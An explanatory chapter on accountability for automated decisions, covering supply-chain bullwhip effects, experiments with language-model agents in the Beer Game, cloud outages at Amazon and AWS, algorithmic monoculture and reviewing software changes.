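Even when everyone agrees that a decision was wrong, it may be unclear who has to answer for it. Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision. Liability is the legal duty to bear its consequences, for instance by paying damages or a fine. A remedy is what the injured person gets, such as a reopened account or back pay. A company can explain a decision, pay a fine or provide a remedy without doing the other two. The drivers in Amsterdam won explanations from Uber but did not get their jobs back, and if Uber loses its appeal against the Dutch fine, the money won't go to the drivers.

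In the example of the courier with the badly lit selfie, the platform bought its face-matching software from a vendor. The vendor warns in the manual that the software is unreliable in poor light, but a manager still expects each reviewer to handle 300 cases per shift. The reviewer spends 96 seconds on the courier's case and approves the suspension, and the courier loses $1,000.

Suppose a retailer wants 400 umbrellas. The supplier has started selling them in boxes of ten and changed its catalogue without telling anyone, so the retailer's software orders 400 boxes. A planner approves the order as one line in a list of 900, and the retailer receives 3,600 more umbrellas than it wanted. The table shows who would plausibly answer for each mistake, though contracts and national laws differ.

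| | Wrongful suspension | Oversized order |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer or planner | Explains what she checked; at fault only if she had the time and information to do better | The same |
| Manager | Explains the quota and why he ignored the warning about light | Explains why no limit stopped an order ten times the usual size |
| Platform or retailer | Owes the courier reasons and his account back, and compensation if it broke the law | Probably has to honour the order and bears the loss first |
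| Software vendor | Answers to the platform under their contract, rarely to the courier | Answers to the retailer if the software should have read the box size, often only up to an agreed cap |
| Supplier | Not involved | Answers if it had a duty to announce the change, or saw that the order was a mistake and shipped it anyway |

The courier should be able to hold the platform responsible without working out whose fault the error was. He has no contract with the vendor and can't see its manual. If the platform could send him to the vendor, the vendor would reply that the platform chose the quota, and he might spend months going back and forth between them. The platform can much more easily pay him and then recover some of the money from the vendor. The retailer and the supplier can negotiate about the umbrellas, perhaps by returning most of them, and the retailer's case will depend on whether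 it kept the old version of the catalogue.

A nominal human reviewer can make liability harder to establish. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that a proposed EU directive on AI liability would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim a "human in the loop" without saying what that person did. The EU has withdrawn the proposal, but Article 22 of the GDPR still creates a similar incentive.

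### The moral crumple zone

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the person protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Chiodo and colleagues warn that this can keep a faulty system in use.

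The platform might dismiss the reviewer who approved the courier's suspension and tell a newspaper that it was "human error", but her replacement would have the same software, the same screen and the same 96 seconds. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish failures of the machine, the workflow, the screen, the person and outside circumstances such as pressure from an employer. Here, the software misread a dark photograph, the workflow left too little time, and the screen may not have shown the vendor's warning.

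Still, there is a good case for naming a responsible person. When a whole company is responsible, each department can blame another, and the courier receives an email that nobody has signed. A named person has to tell him that she looked at his photographs and why she refused. She'll probably look more carefully if she knows she has to explain her decision. Vargas Penagos notes that UNESCO recommends always assigning legal and ethical responsibility for AI systems to people or legal entities. A company is a legal entity, so the recommendation doesn't require it to name an employee. Griffin and Stallman see little need for a human reviewer just to make someone accountable for content moderation, because the DSA already regulates the platform's own liability.

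Chiodo and colleagues argue that when a person and a system pass a task back and forth more often, the result becomes easier to explain, but it becomes harder to say who is responsible for it. For example, if a dispatcher changes a route five times in response to the software's suggestions and the lorry ends up at a flooded loading bay, the log would show how the route came about, but not necessarily whose mistake sent the lorry there.

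A sensible compromise is to hold people responsible for what they control. The reviewer should answer for a suspension if she had twenty minutes to review it and didn't open the photographs. The person named as responsible for the whole system should be someone who can reduce the quota, change the matching threshold or switch the software off, such as the head of the accounts team. The company should still pay the courier, whoever made the mistake.

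The head of the accounts team could become a scapegoat too, if she is responsible for wrongful suspensions but has no budget to prevent them. She should therefore put her requests in writing. If she asked in March for twenty minutes per case and the finance director refused, he should have to explain the suspensions in April.

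## How ordering errors grow along a supply chain

If a retailer's software orders 400 boxes of umbrellas instead of 400 umbrellas, the supplier's software may treat the order as a sign of rising demand and order more umbrellas from the factory. The factory may then buy more fabric. Neither the supplier nor the factory can see that the retailer's customers want no more umbrellas than before.

Orders can mislead suppliers even when nobody has made a mistake. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, describe the bullwhip effect, in which a company's orders to its supplier vary more than its own sales, and the variation grows with each step up the chain. The name comes from Procter & Gamble, the maker of Pampers nappies. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, and *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), their companion article for managers, reports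 that retail sales of Pampers fluctuated only moderately. Distributors' orders varied much more, and Procter & Gamble's orders for materials varied more still.

### Four causes

Lee and colleagues start with an idealised shop that has no bullwhip effect. It doesn't forecast from past sales, its supplier never runs out, placing an order costs nothing, and the price never changes. The shop's best policy is to refill its shelf to the same level every week. If customers buy 90 umbrellas, it orders 90, so its orders vary exactly as much as its sales. Removing any one of the four conditions can make its orders vary more than its sales.

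When a shop forecasts demand from past sales, a good week leads it to order more than it sold. If it sells 120 umbrellas instead of the usual 100, it replaces the 120 and adds a few because it now expects higher sales. The supplier sees only the order and uses it for its own forecast. Long delivery times make the swings in orders larger, because the shop has to stock up for more weeks of higher expected sales.

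Shortages give customers a reason to order more than they need. If a supplier can fill only half of each order, a shop that needs 100 printers is better off ordering 200. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, orders surged, and the company couldn't tell how many reflected real demand. Many resellers cancelled their orders once the rationing ended. According to Lee and colleagues, the excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost Hewlett-Packard millions of dollars.

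Companies also save money by ordering in batches, for example to fill a lorry. Suppose 20 shops each sell an average of 10 umbrellas a day, with a standard deviation of 5, and order every five days. If four shops order each day, the supplier's daily orders average 200 with a standard deviation of about 22, the same as customers' total daily purchases. If the shops' ordering days are random, the standard deviation rises to 92. If they all order on Mondays, it is about 400.

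Finally, temporary discounts encourage companies to buy early. A shop that buys three months' worth of soup during a promotion may order none for the next three months, although its customers eat as much soup as before.

Each of these responses makes sense for the company that chooses it, so Lee and colleagues recommend changing the rules and information that companies work with instead of trying to improve buyers' judgement. For example, suppliers can get access to sales data, or divide scarce goods according to past sales instead of current orders.

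### How much the swings grow

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the bullwhip effect in a simple supply chain*, calculated how much forecasting contributes. Their shop forecasts weekly demand by averaging the last *p* weeks and aims to have enough stock for the *L* weeks that a delivery takes. Each week it replaces what it has just sold and adjusts for any change in its target stock. As a new week enters the average and the oldest drops out, the average changes by 1/*p* of the difference between them. The target changes by *L*/*p* of that difference. A book chapter by the same researchers, Chen, Drezner and colleagues' *The Bullwhip Effect*, gives the resulting rule, leaving aside adjustments to safety stock:

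order = (1 + *L*/*p*) × latest demand − (*L*/*p*) × demand that drops out of the average.

If demand in one week is independent of demand in another, the variances of the two terms add up:

Var(orders)/Var(demand) ≥ (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*².

The two sides are equal if the shop doesn't adjust its safety stock for recent forecast errors. In the model, the shop can return stock for free when the rule produces a negative order. This is unrealistic, but the researchers' simulations suggest that it makes little difference.

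With a two-week delivery time and a ten-week average, the ratio is 1.48 for each echelon. If four echelons each forecast from the orders they receive, the variance grows to 1.48⁴, or about 4.8 times that of customer demand. If all four use the shop's sales data instead, the delivery times add up to eight weeks and the ratio is

1 + 2 × 8/10 + 2 × 8²/10² ≈ 3.9.

Sharing data therefore reduces the effect without eliminating it, because each company still adjusts its own stock when the forecast changes. The benefit is larger when deliveries are slow. With four-week delivery times, the variance would grow about 20-fold without data sharing and about 9-fold with it.

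The choice of forecasting method can matter more than shared data. Many companies use exponential smoothing, which gives recent weeks more weight than older ones. If a company tunes it to be as accurate as the ten-week average when demand is steady, the ratio for each echelon rises from 1.48 to 1.87, which compounds to about 12 over four echelons. A team that compared the two methods only on accuracy would see no difference. A 40-week average would keep the combined ratio for all four echelons at about 1.5, but the company would take months to recognise a real change in demand.

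### One false reading of 100 umbrellas

Suppose a shop sells 1,000 umbrellas a week, and one week an error at the till adds 100 sales that never happened. All four companies in the chain use the two-week delivery time and ten-week average, so each raises its order by 120% of the increase it sees. Ten weeks later, the false figure drops out of the shop's average, and orders fall below normal. The table ignores the time it takes for an order to reach the next company.

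| | Change in order at once | After ten weeks | After twenty weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | +120 | −20 | 0 |
| Wholesaler | +144 | −48 | +4 |
| Distributor | +173 | −86 | +14 |
| Factory | +207 | −138 | +35 |

A reviewer at the factory could check its order and find nothing wrong. The distributor has ordered 1,173 umbrellas instead of 1,000, which raises the ten-week average by about 17. Keeping two weeks' stock at the higher rate requires another 35 umbrellas, so the factory should make 1,207. Reviewers at the other three companies would also find nothing wrong with their own companies' orders. All four decisions would therefore count as correct in an audit that counts a decision as wrong only if the software had the data to make a better one.

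She couldn't reject the order just because it was large, either. If customers had really started buying 100 more umbrellas every week, the first round of orders would be the same, and cutting the factory's order could leave the shop short. To find the mistake, somebody has to check the till records or count the umbrellas on the shelf.

Correcting the error can also distort orders. If the shop counts its stock, finds 100 umbrellas that its records list as sold and orders 100 fewer, the wholesaler orders 120 fewer, the distributor 144 and the factory 173. The shop needs to tell its supplier that the smaller order corrects a mistake.

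Sharing sales data would only reduce the factory's extra order from 207 to 180, because the data contain the false reading. It would help much more with the mistaken order for 400 boxes, because the supplier could see that the shop's sales hadn't changed.

### The Beer Game

Business schools teach the bullwhip effect with the Beer Game, which dates from the 1960s. Four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the factory decides how many cases of beer to brew, and the other players decide how many to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. Deliveries take about two weeks. The players all try to keep the whole chain's costs low. In the classic version, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week from then on.

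People usually handle this single change badly. In 1989 John Sterman blamed the players' reasoning, especially their tendency to forget beer they had ordered but not yet received. Lee and colleagues accept this but point out that players who know little about demand also have good reason to treat a large order as information about it. Both explanations seem partly right. Later experiments by Croson and Donohue removed the usual operational causes, and the effect persisted.

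In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with language-model agents. Each week, an agent received its stock, its unfilled orders, the latest order from its customer and some recent history, and replied with the number of cases to order. A case in stock cost $0.50 a week and an unfilled order for a case cost $1. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Microsoft's Phi-4 broke basic ordering rules more than a quarter of the time.

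For their main test of reliability, the researchers had three models play the same 25-week game 30 times, with identical customers and instructions. The last column gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

| Model in all four roles | Mean cost | Worst of 30 runs | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | $4,026 | $8,912 | 52% |
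| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $2,847 | 26% |

The paper's text gives the range of variation as 26% to 45%, but its table includes a value of 52%. GPT-5 mini and Qwen-3 4B are small models, so the results don't show how steadily the most capable models of 2026 would order.

### How good were the students?

The researchers compared the agents with 12 groups of Georgia Tech students, more than 100 people in all. In a 20-week version of the game, the student teams' costs averaged $3,207, while GPT-5 mini's averaged $2,142, or 33% less. Qwen did best. When it also received current customer demand and had a spending limit, its costs averaged $652, about 80% less than the students'.

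The students' average is a misleading benchmark because a few very expensive games raised it. The median team spent $1,735, and seven of the eleven teams included in the average spent less than GPT-5 mini did on average. Qwen's result is more impressive, since $652 is below even the best team's $695.50. The researchers left out a twelfth team, which spent $208,920. If that figure isn't a recording error, that team's failure was far more expensive than any of the agents' failures in the table.

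The 25-week benchmark is also inconsistent, because the paper reports an average of $6,739 but the six results it includes average $6,239. The table for the 20-week game lists the best model as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, while the text calls it Qwen-3 4B. This matters because Long and colleagues attribute the good results to newer models' ability to reason, and Qwen2.5 is an older model.

### Agent bullwhip

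The ordinary bullwhip effect concerns changes from week to week within one game. Long and colleagues add a comparison between games. They take the same company in the same week of every run and calculate how much its orders differ:

*σ*²ₖ,ₜ = Varᵣ(*q*ₖ,ₜ),

where *q* is the order, *k* the company's position in the chain, *t* the week and *r* the run. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows from one company to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next at the same company. For example, the retailer might order eight cases in week 15 of every run, while the factory makes none in one run and 40 in another.

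When Qwen placed the orders, the retailer's differed only slightly between runs, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences also tended to increase as the game went on. If an agent orders three cases too many in week 5, its stock is different in week 8, so both the agent and its suppliers face different decisions from then on.

To separate the effect of customers from the effect of the agents, the researchers split the variance into two parts:

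Var(*q*) = Var_D(E[*q* | *D*]) + E_D[Var(*q* | *D*)],

where *D* is customer demand over the whole game. The first part measures how much the average order changes when demand changes, and the second how much orders still differ when demand is the same. Suppose an agent orders 10 cases on average when demand is low and 20 when it is high, and both are equally likely. The demand-driven variance is 25. If its orders also differ between identical runs with a standard deviation of 6, the decision-driven variance is 36, so the agent itself causes more than half of the total.

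In one test, customers bought exactly four cases every week in every run, so changes in demand could not have caused any variation in orders. Orders still varied, and the variation again increased up the chain and over time. Conventional ordering software normally produces the same order from the same input, so its decision-driven variance is zero, although it can still cause the ordinary bullwhip effect.

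A simple mathematical model in the paper shows how small inconsistencies add up. If an agent sets its stock target one case too high this week, it orders one case too many now and, once it returns to the right target, one too few next week. The variance of its orders is therefore twice the variance *σ*² of its targets. Each company further up the chain then multiplies that variance by at least a factor *Γ* and adds its own. If all four agents are equally inconsistent, the factory's variance is at least

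2*σ*²(1 + *Γ* + *Γ*² + *Γ*³).

If *Γ* is 1.87, as in the exponential-smoothing example, this is about 26*σ*². If each agent's target varied with a standard deviation of one case, the factory's orders would have a standard deviation of about five cases. Language models may not follow such a formula, and Long and colleagues don't claim they do.

### Why voting didn't help

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and then 100 answers for every order. The orders still varied widely between runs, and extreme orders remained. Using the median gave similar results.

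Long and colleagues conclude that the model lacks a sound ordering policy. For instance, it overreacts to unfilled orders or ignores beer already on its way, and asking it again reproduces the same poor reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's orders vary between runs, and a model that made the same mistake every time would produce the same orders in every run.

Close votes may explain part of the rest. Suppose the model answers "8 cases" 45% of the time, "16 cases" 42% of the time and something else otherwise. Even with 100 answers per vote, "16 cases" would beat "8 cases" more than a third of the time. Two runs could therefore diverge in week 5 because of a nearly tied vote, and the delays in the chain would then widen the difference. A company can trust a large majority for one order more than a narrow one, but a large majority can still be wrong.

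### Caps on orders and budgets

A cap limits what an agent can do when its reasoning fails. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget, so an agent that ran out of beer couldn't respond with an enormous order. In the 20-week game, the budgets reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen. In the 25-week game, Qwen's average cost fell by 22% and its worst result by 45%, while the variation between its runs fell from 26% to 12%.

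These are large gains for a rule that a programmer could write in an afternoon, and the company doesn't need access to the inside of the model. But the researchers knew that customers would buy 184 cases over the 25 weeks, and they set the budget at twice the total customer demand. A retailer has to guess what demand will be. If it sets the budget too high, the agent can still order far too much, and if it sets it too low, the agent may have no money left when demand rises. Long and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the budget is difficult.

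Caps also do little about moderate errors. Lee and colleagues describe a common kind of contract in which a buyer sends its supplier a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer can change the forecast by up to 30% after four weeks, and the revised figure by up to 15% four weeks later. The result is binding. A forecast of 1,000 umbrellas can therefore end up between 595 and 1,495. The contract would stop the order for 400 boxes, which was ten times too large, but it would allow the 207 extra umbrellas caused by the false reading.

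A very tight cap would keep the factory's orders steady but might cost more than it saved. In *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs*, Chen and Samroengraja studied a factory that supplies several shops and found that making the factory's orders less volatile doesn't necessarily reduce the chain's total costs. The shops may run out of stock more often, for example, or need more inventory. A company should therefore judge a cap by its effect on costs and shortages. When an order exceeds the cap, asking a planner about the excess may be better than rejecting it automatically, because the planner may know that a festival has doubled demand.

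### Better information

Agents can also make better decisions with more information, but only if it is the right information. When Long and colleagues told all four agents what customers were buying that week, costs fell by 18% for GPT-5 mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick and 7% for Qwen. Adding a five-week history and an analysis of its volatility greatly helped the older GPT-4o mini, but the newer models did worse with these additions than with the current week's figure alone. Information about stock often made the bullwhip effect worse, although it usually helps people.

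Small changes to an agent's instructions may also matter. The researchers replaced the goal of minimising total costs with a more specific one about unfilled orders and storage costs. In their figures for the 20-week game, average costs then rose by 22% for GPT-5 mini and 70% for Qwen, although they call the effect on the newer models negligible. A company should probably test a new sentence in an agent's instructions as carefully as a new version of its software.

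In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) let agents tell each other how their orders would change in other circumstances. A retailer's agent might tell the wholesaler that it would order 15 more cases if demand rose by 10%, and that the current surge looks temporary. In a 20-round Beer Game, these agents had an average cost of $4,251, compared with $7,300 for agents that shared only their orders and reasons. Their orders settled within three or four rounds of a jump in demand, instead of taking more than ten. The shop's agent could have used such a message to warn the factory about the 100 false umbrella sales, if it had some reason to doubt them. But Chopra and colleagues used an old, small model and ran only three to five trials per setting, too few to learn much about rare failures.

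### Training the agents

Long and colleagues achieved their best results by training Qwen with reinforcement learning. The model played batches of simulated games with randomly generated demand. After each batch, the training method compared the games and made the decisions that had led to lower costs more likely. One model learned from all four roles, and separate copies of it then played the game without sharing information.

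On the classic demand pattern, training reduced the average cost from $1,585 to $952 and the worst of 30 results from $2,847 to $1,353. The variation between runs fell from 26% to 13%, almost the same as with the budget cap. No company ordered 100 cases or more in any week, although the agents had no spending limit. Adding the cap to the trained model improved the results only slightly more.

The researchers also trained four separate models, each on the costs of its own role. This made the chain perform worse than with no training. They conclude that good training requires cost information from the whole chain. Their experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the successful version also rewarded each decision according to the costs of the agent that made it. That version may have done better mainly because a single model learned from experience in all four roles.

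The method would be hard to use in a real supply chain. A supermarket, its wholesaler and a brewery are separate companies, and the supermarket may not want the brewery to learn how much it loses when beer runs out. If they did train a shared model, its faults would affect all of them. One company could more easily introduce a budget cap on its own, though the cap can't stop the others from placing panic orders.

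### What the game leaves out

A real wholesaler supplies many shops, and the shops' mistakes partly cancel out if those mistakes are independent. One shop's 100 false sales hardly matter to a wholesaler that delivers 100,000 umbrellas a week. But supplying many shops doesn't remove the bullwhip effect. Chen and colleagues modelled several shops and found the same lower bound on the growth in variance as for a single shop.

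Unlike real buyers, Beer Game players also can't telephone their suppliers, switch to another one or send goods back. On the other hand, the game has no promotions, no strikes and only one product. A study by Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, cited by Long and colleagues, found that the strength of the bullwhip effect differs between real operating environments. Results from the game are therefore good evidence that inconsistent agents can destabilise a chain, but they can't be used to estimate how much money a supermarket would lose.

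A supermarket could learn more by replaying last year's sales to its agents 30 times, with the same starting stock each time, and comparing their orders. It can't do this with live orders because each week happens only once. Even in a replay, the supermarket would have to guess how suppliers would have reacted to different orders.

The average cost of those 30 runs is a reasonable guide for the supermarket itself if it uses agents for 1,000 products and their failures are independent, because a few very costly failures will hardly affect its total costs. But the supermarket should look at more than the average, because a small brewery that sells it one beer doesn't have that protection. GPT-5 mini's runs cost $3,927 on average, but the brewery could face the run that cost $8,644 and have no other products to make up for it.

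Thirty runs are also too few to reveal rare disasters. If an agent places a ruinous order in one run out of 100, a company would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That many runs would be impractical with students but should be affordable with software.

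## How one fault reaches many decisions and companies at once

A false sale at one shop's till distorts orders gradually, because each company up the chain reacts to the one below it. A common-cause failure affects many decisions or companies at the same moment, because they all depend on the same faulty component, such as a map, a cloud service or a language model. For example, 50 bakeries might be unable to order flour because their shared ordering software has crashed. In a cascade, one company's stoppage spreads because its customers run out of supplies and its suppliers lose their orders. The bakeries would be caught in a cascade if they couldn't get flour because the only mill had burned down.

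A second supplier protects well against a cascade but may not help against a common cause. Suppose a retailer uses two carriers, and each fails to deliver on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both carriers fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If half of each carrier's failures come from route-planning software that both use, they fail together on almost two days a year.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

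On 5 March 2026, many American shoppers couldn't check out on Amazon or see prices. The outage began at about 2 p.m. Eastern time, according to CNA's *Amazon largely back up after outage hits thousands of US users*, and lasted six hours, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages linked to AI coding* reports that US orders fell by 99% and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders, or about 290 a second over six hours. Some of those customers presumably came back the next day, so Amazon may have lost far fewer sales than orders.

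The Indian Express reports that an unapproved change to the live system was one of the main causes of the six-hour outage. Three days earlier, a smaller failure had shown shoppers the wrong delivery times and led to 120,000 lost orders. The newspaper names Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, as a main contributor to the smaller failure. These details come from press accounts of internal documents, and the accounts don't always agree. For example, The Indian Express dates the six-hour outage to 2 March, while CNA's same-day report supports 5 March.

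The press and Amazon also disagree about the role of AI. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. If this was the failure of 2 March, AI contributed to the loss of 120,000 orders but not to the loss of the 6.3 million.

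The wiki could have misled the engineer even without AI. Amazon admitted that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have, and this matters more for oversight than AI's role. A typing mistake that would normally affect one product page can shut down the whole store if it is made in a setting that every page uses.

According to Rogelberg's *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026), the Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. But Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, again citing internal documents, describes stricter reviews for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Amazon's denial and this account could both be true, since the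 reset seems to cover critical changes whether or not AI helped write them.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon's March outages affected only its own online shop. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at its cloud division, AWS, also affected other companies. According to CNA, the fault took thousands of apps, payment systems and workplaces offline for hours.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a database service in Virginia. Other programs find the database through DNS, the internet's address book. One AWS program keeps writing updated lists of addresses, and three others, in separate locations, apply the latest list. Before it starts applying a list, each checks that the list is newer than the one in use.

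That night one of the three programs was unusually slow. While it worked, another installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones. The slow program's earlier check had been correct but was now out of date, so it replaced the new list with its own old one. The clean-up then deleted that old list, which left the database without an address. The automation couldn't repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

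AWS ran three copies so that the service would keep running if one failed. But all three could write to the same entry, so one copy could overwrite another's work, which could not have happened with a single copy. The fault had also been in the system for some time, so a reviewer checking that day's changes would not have found it.

Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses in under three hours. Full recovery took almost twelve hours more because the failure had spread inside AWS. Physical servers need a kind of lease from a management system before they can take on new work, and many leases had expired during the outage. When the database came back, so many servers requested new leases that the requests timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually cleared the backlog by slowing incoming work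 and restarting machines.

A backlog of network settings then caused automatic health checks to flag working equipment as broken and remove it, and engineers switched off the automatic removal. A company that automates repairs to its automated systems therefore needs to limit how much those repairs can change. AWS said it would add such a limit, which is similar to a cap on orders that restrains an agent with a wrong demand estimate.

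Customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia lagged. But systems in other regions also failed if they had a hidden dependency on Virginia. Some customers of an AWS data-analysis service couldn't log in anywhere in the world, because the service looked up their user groups in Virginia. A delivery platform that pays for a backup should occasionally switch off the main system to check whether the backup works without it.

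### Many companies using the same model

Companies that rely on the same model can also fail together when nothing has crashed, because they all repeat its mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the argument that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each company but leave society worse off than separate, less accurate judgements would, because its errors coincide. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised this argument in 2021.

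Suppose 100,000 honest couriers each apply to three delivery platforms, and each platform's face-matching software wrongly rejects 1% of them. If the three programs err independently, about 2,940 couriers are rejected by one platform, 30 by two and probably nobody by all three. If the platforms use the same software and the same photographs, 1,000 couriers can't work for any of them. There are about 3,000 wrongful rejections in both cases, so separate audits of the three platforms would find the same 1% error rate and wouldn't show whether the same couriers had been rejected by all three.

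Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are less sure that shared algorithms are worse. They doubt that sharing raises the risk of excluding people everywhere, and they reject the analogy with farming, where one disease can wipe out a crop planted from a single variety. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so these doubts don't come from someone hostile to the idea. The courier example generously assumes that separate programs would err independently. Language models from different developers already share many errors, and so do people with the same prejudices. Sharing one program also means making one correction instead of three.

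When many shippers use similar models to choose a carrier, most of them may choose the same one. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a market in which 50 shippers used language models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to choose among 20 carriers for 30 days. On the first day, with OpenAI's models, 34 to 38 of the 50 shippers picked the same carrier. The other companies' models also chose that carrier most often. The carriers could handle 27 to 70 tons a day and the average load was 16 tons, so even the largest carrier could have taken only about four of those loads.

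The market partly corrected this, as the crowded carrier raised its price and some shippers tried cheaper newcomers. Splitting the shippers among the three model vendors had no clear effect on concentration, but showing how much capacity each carrier had left reduced it by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus, the benefit they got after paying for transport. A simple formula that scored every carrier in the same way also sent most shippers to the same few, so conventional software can cause this problem too.

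The simulation shows how far a mistake could spread, though not that the models chose badly, since it is reasonable to pick a cheap and reliable carrier. If the platform listed a carrier's price as $300 instead of $3,000, most shippers might try to book that carrier the same morning, whichever model they used. Using a different vendor's model therefore gives a shipper little protection when everyone relies on the same data. A freight platform could do more by checking the data and displaying each carrier's remaining capacity.

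### One closure and a quarter of Hungary's output

A fire, a bankruptcy or a software failure can start a cascade by keeping a factory from shipping. *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026) cites an estimate that, after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, indirect losses at firms the disaster hadn't damaged came to 2.3% of the country's GDP, more than 100 times the direct losses.

Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, estimated which Hungarian companies could cause widespread economic damage if they closed. They used anonymised value added tax records, which show how much one company buys from another. After dropping one-off purchases, they had a network of 91,595 companies for 2017. They then simulated closing each company in turn.

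In the simulation, a closed company delivers nothing and buys nothing. Its suppliers lose sales in proportion to what they sold it. For its customers, the effect depends on the product. A tyre factory without rubber has to stop, even if everything else arrives, while losing a non-essential service only lowers its output in proportion. The simulation passes these losses on from company to company until they hardly change any more. The researchers' economic systemic risk index is the share of total output lost:

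ESRI = Σ (*s*ᵢ/*S*)(1 − *h*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is company *i*'s sales, *S* is the sales of all companies together and *h*ᵢ is the share of its normal output that company *i* can still produce. A company with 2% of all sales that loses half its output adds one percentage point to the index.

The index was close to zero for most companies. According to the study's 2021 preprint, only 165 had a value above 1%. But 32 companies, or 0.035% of the total, each had a value of about 23%, so the closure of any one would affect almost a quarter of the network's output. A company's size was a poor guide to whether it was among the 32. About two-thirds of them depended on one another so heavily that if one stopped, they all would. The rest were small companies that supplied something the larger group couldn't operate without.

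The 23% depends on the model's assumptions as much as on the tax records. When the researchers treated every input as essential, 66 companies had values of about 42%, and when they treated none as essential, the high-risk group disappeared. The model makes companies with small market shares easier to replace, but it leaves out imports and exports and assumes factories have no stocks to use while they look for another supplier. A six-hour software failure at one of the 32 companies would probably do little harm if its customers had two days' worth of parts. The finding that a few companies matter far more than the rest is more reliable than the estimate of exactly how much output would stop.

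Industry averages can't identify these companies. Two electronic component makers chosen at random had a 56% chance of having no supplier industry in common, according to the preprint. Last year's list isn't reliable either, because 12 of the 32 companies in the top group in 2016 had left it by 2017. It has become easier to recalculate the index often, because Devetak and Klimek reduced the computing time for 100,000 companies from about 16 hours to 7 minutes.

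Diem and colleagues recommend backup suppliers for critical products and stocks that last until a replacement is ready. They also suggest that governments use tax data to warn companies about risks beyond their direct suppliers, which most companies can't see. A retailer can start by asking its most important suppliers which software and cloud services they couldn't work without. A backup supplier that relies on the same services as the main one offers less protection than it appears to.

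### Reviewing changes instead of decisions

A company changes its software, settings and data far less often than the software makes decisions. Suppose the example platform makes 40 changes a day. If a second engineer spent two hours reviewing each one, the work would take 80 hours, or ten people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing every decision would take 20,800 people. An engineer who stops a bad map from going live also prevents every detour it would have caused, rather than the single detour a reviewer prevents by catching one bad route.

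The platform has to define "change" broadly enough to include a new fraud threshold, an updated map, a different version of a language model and a new sentence in an agent's instructions, as well as new code. The table gives rough delays for an ordinary change on this platform.

| Control | Failure it prevents | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a second person | A mistyped number or an unauthorised change | Two to eight hours |
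| Test on past data | Errors in situations the platform has met before | One night |
| Staged release | Errors that appear only with live orders and real couriers | Three days |
| Automatic rollback | A brief fault that lasts for hours | None, unless a false alarm undoes a good change |
| Tested stop | Continuing harm when no working version is available | None, apart from regular drills |

### Approval and testing before release

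ITPro's *AWS blames human error and S3's gargantuan scale for outage* describes how, in 2017, an AWS engineer meant to take a few servers offline but entered part of the command incorrectly and removed many more. A colleague might have noticed the mistake if the screen had shown how many servers the command would remove. Likewise, the person approving a change to couriers' pay should see how many trips it affects and which couriers would earn less.

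The software must block unapproved changes, because people in a hurry can ignore a written rule. After an outage in December 2025 that press reports linked to an AI coding tool, Amazon began requiring peer review for access to live AWS systems. The company said misconfigured access controls could cause problems with any developer tool, with or without AI.

A second reviewer adds little if she relies on the same wrong information as the first. Two engineers who consult the same outdated wiki will agree on the same bad command. Approval can also become outdated, like the check in the AWS outage. If a colleague approves a new pay rule on Monday and somebody replaces the map it uses on Tuesday, the software should require approval again before the rule takes effect on Wednesday.

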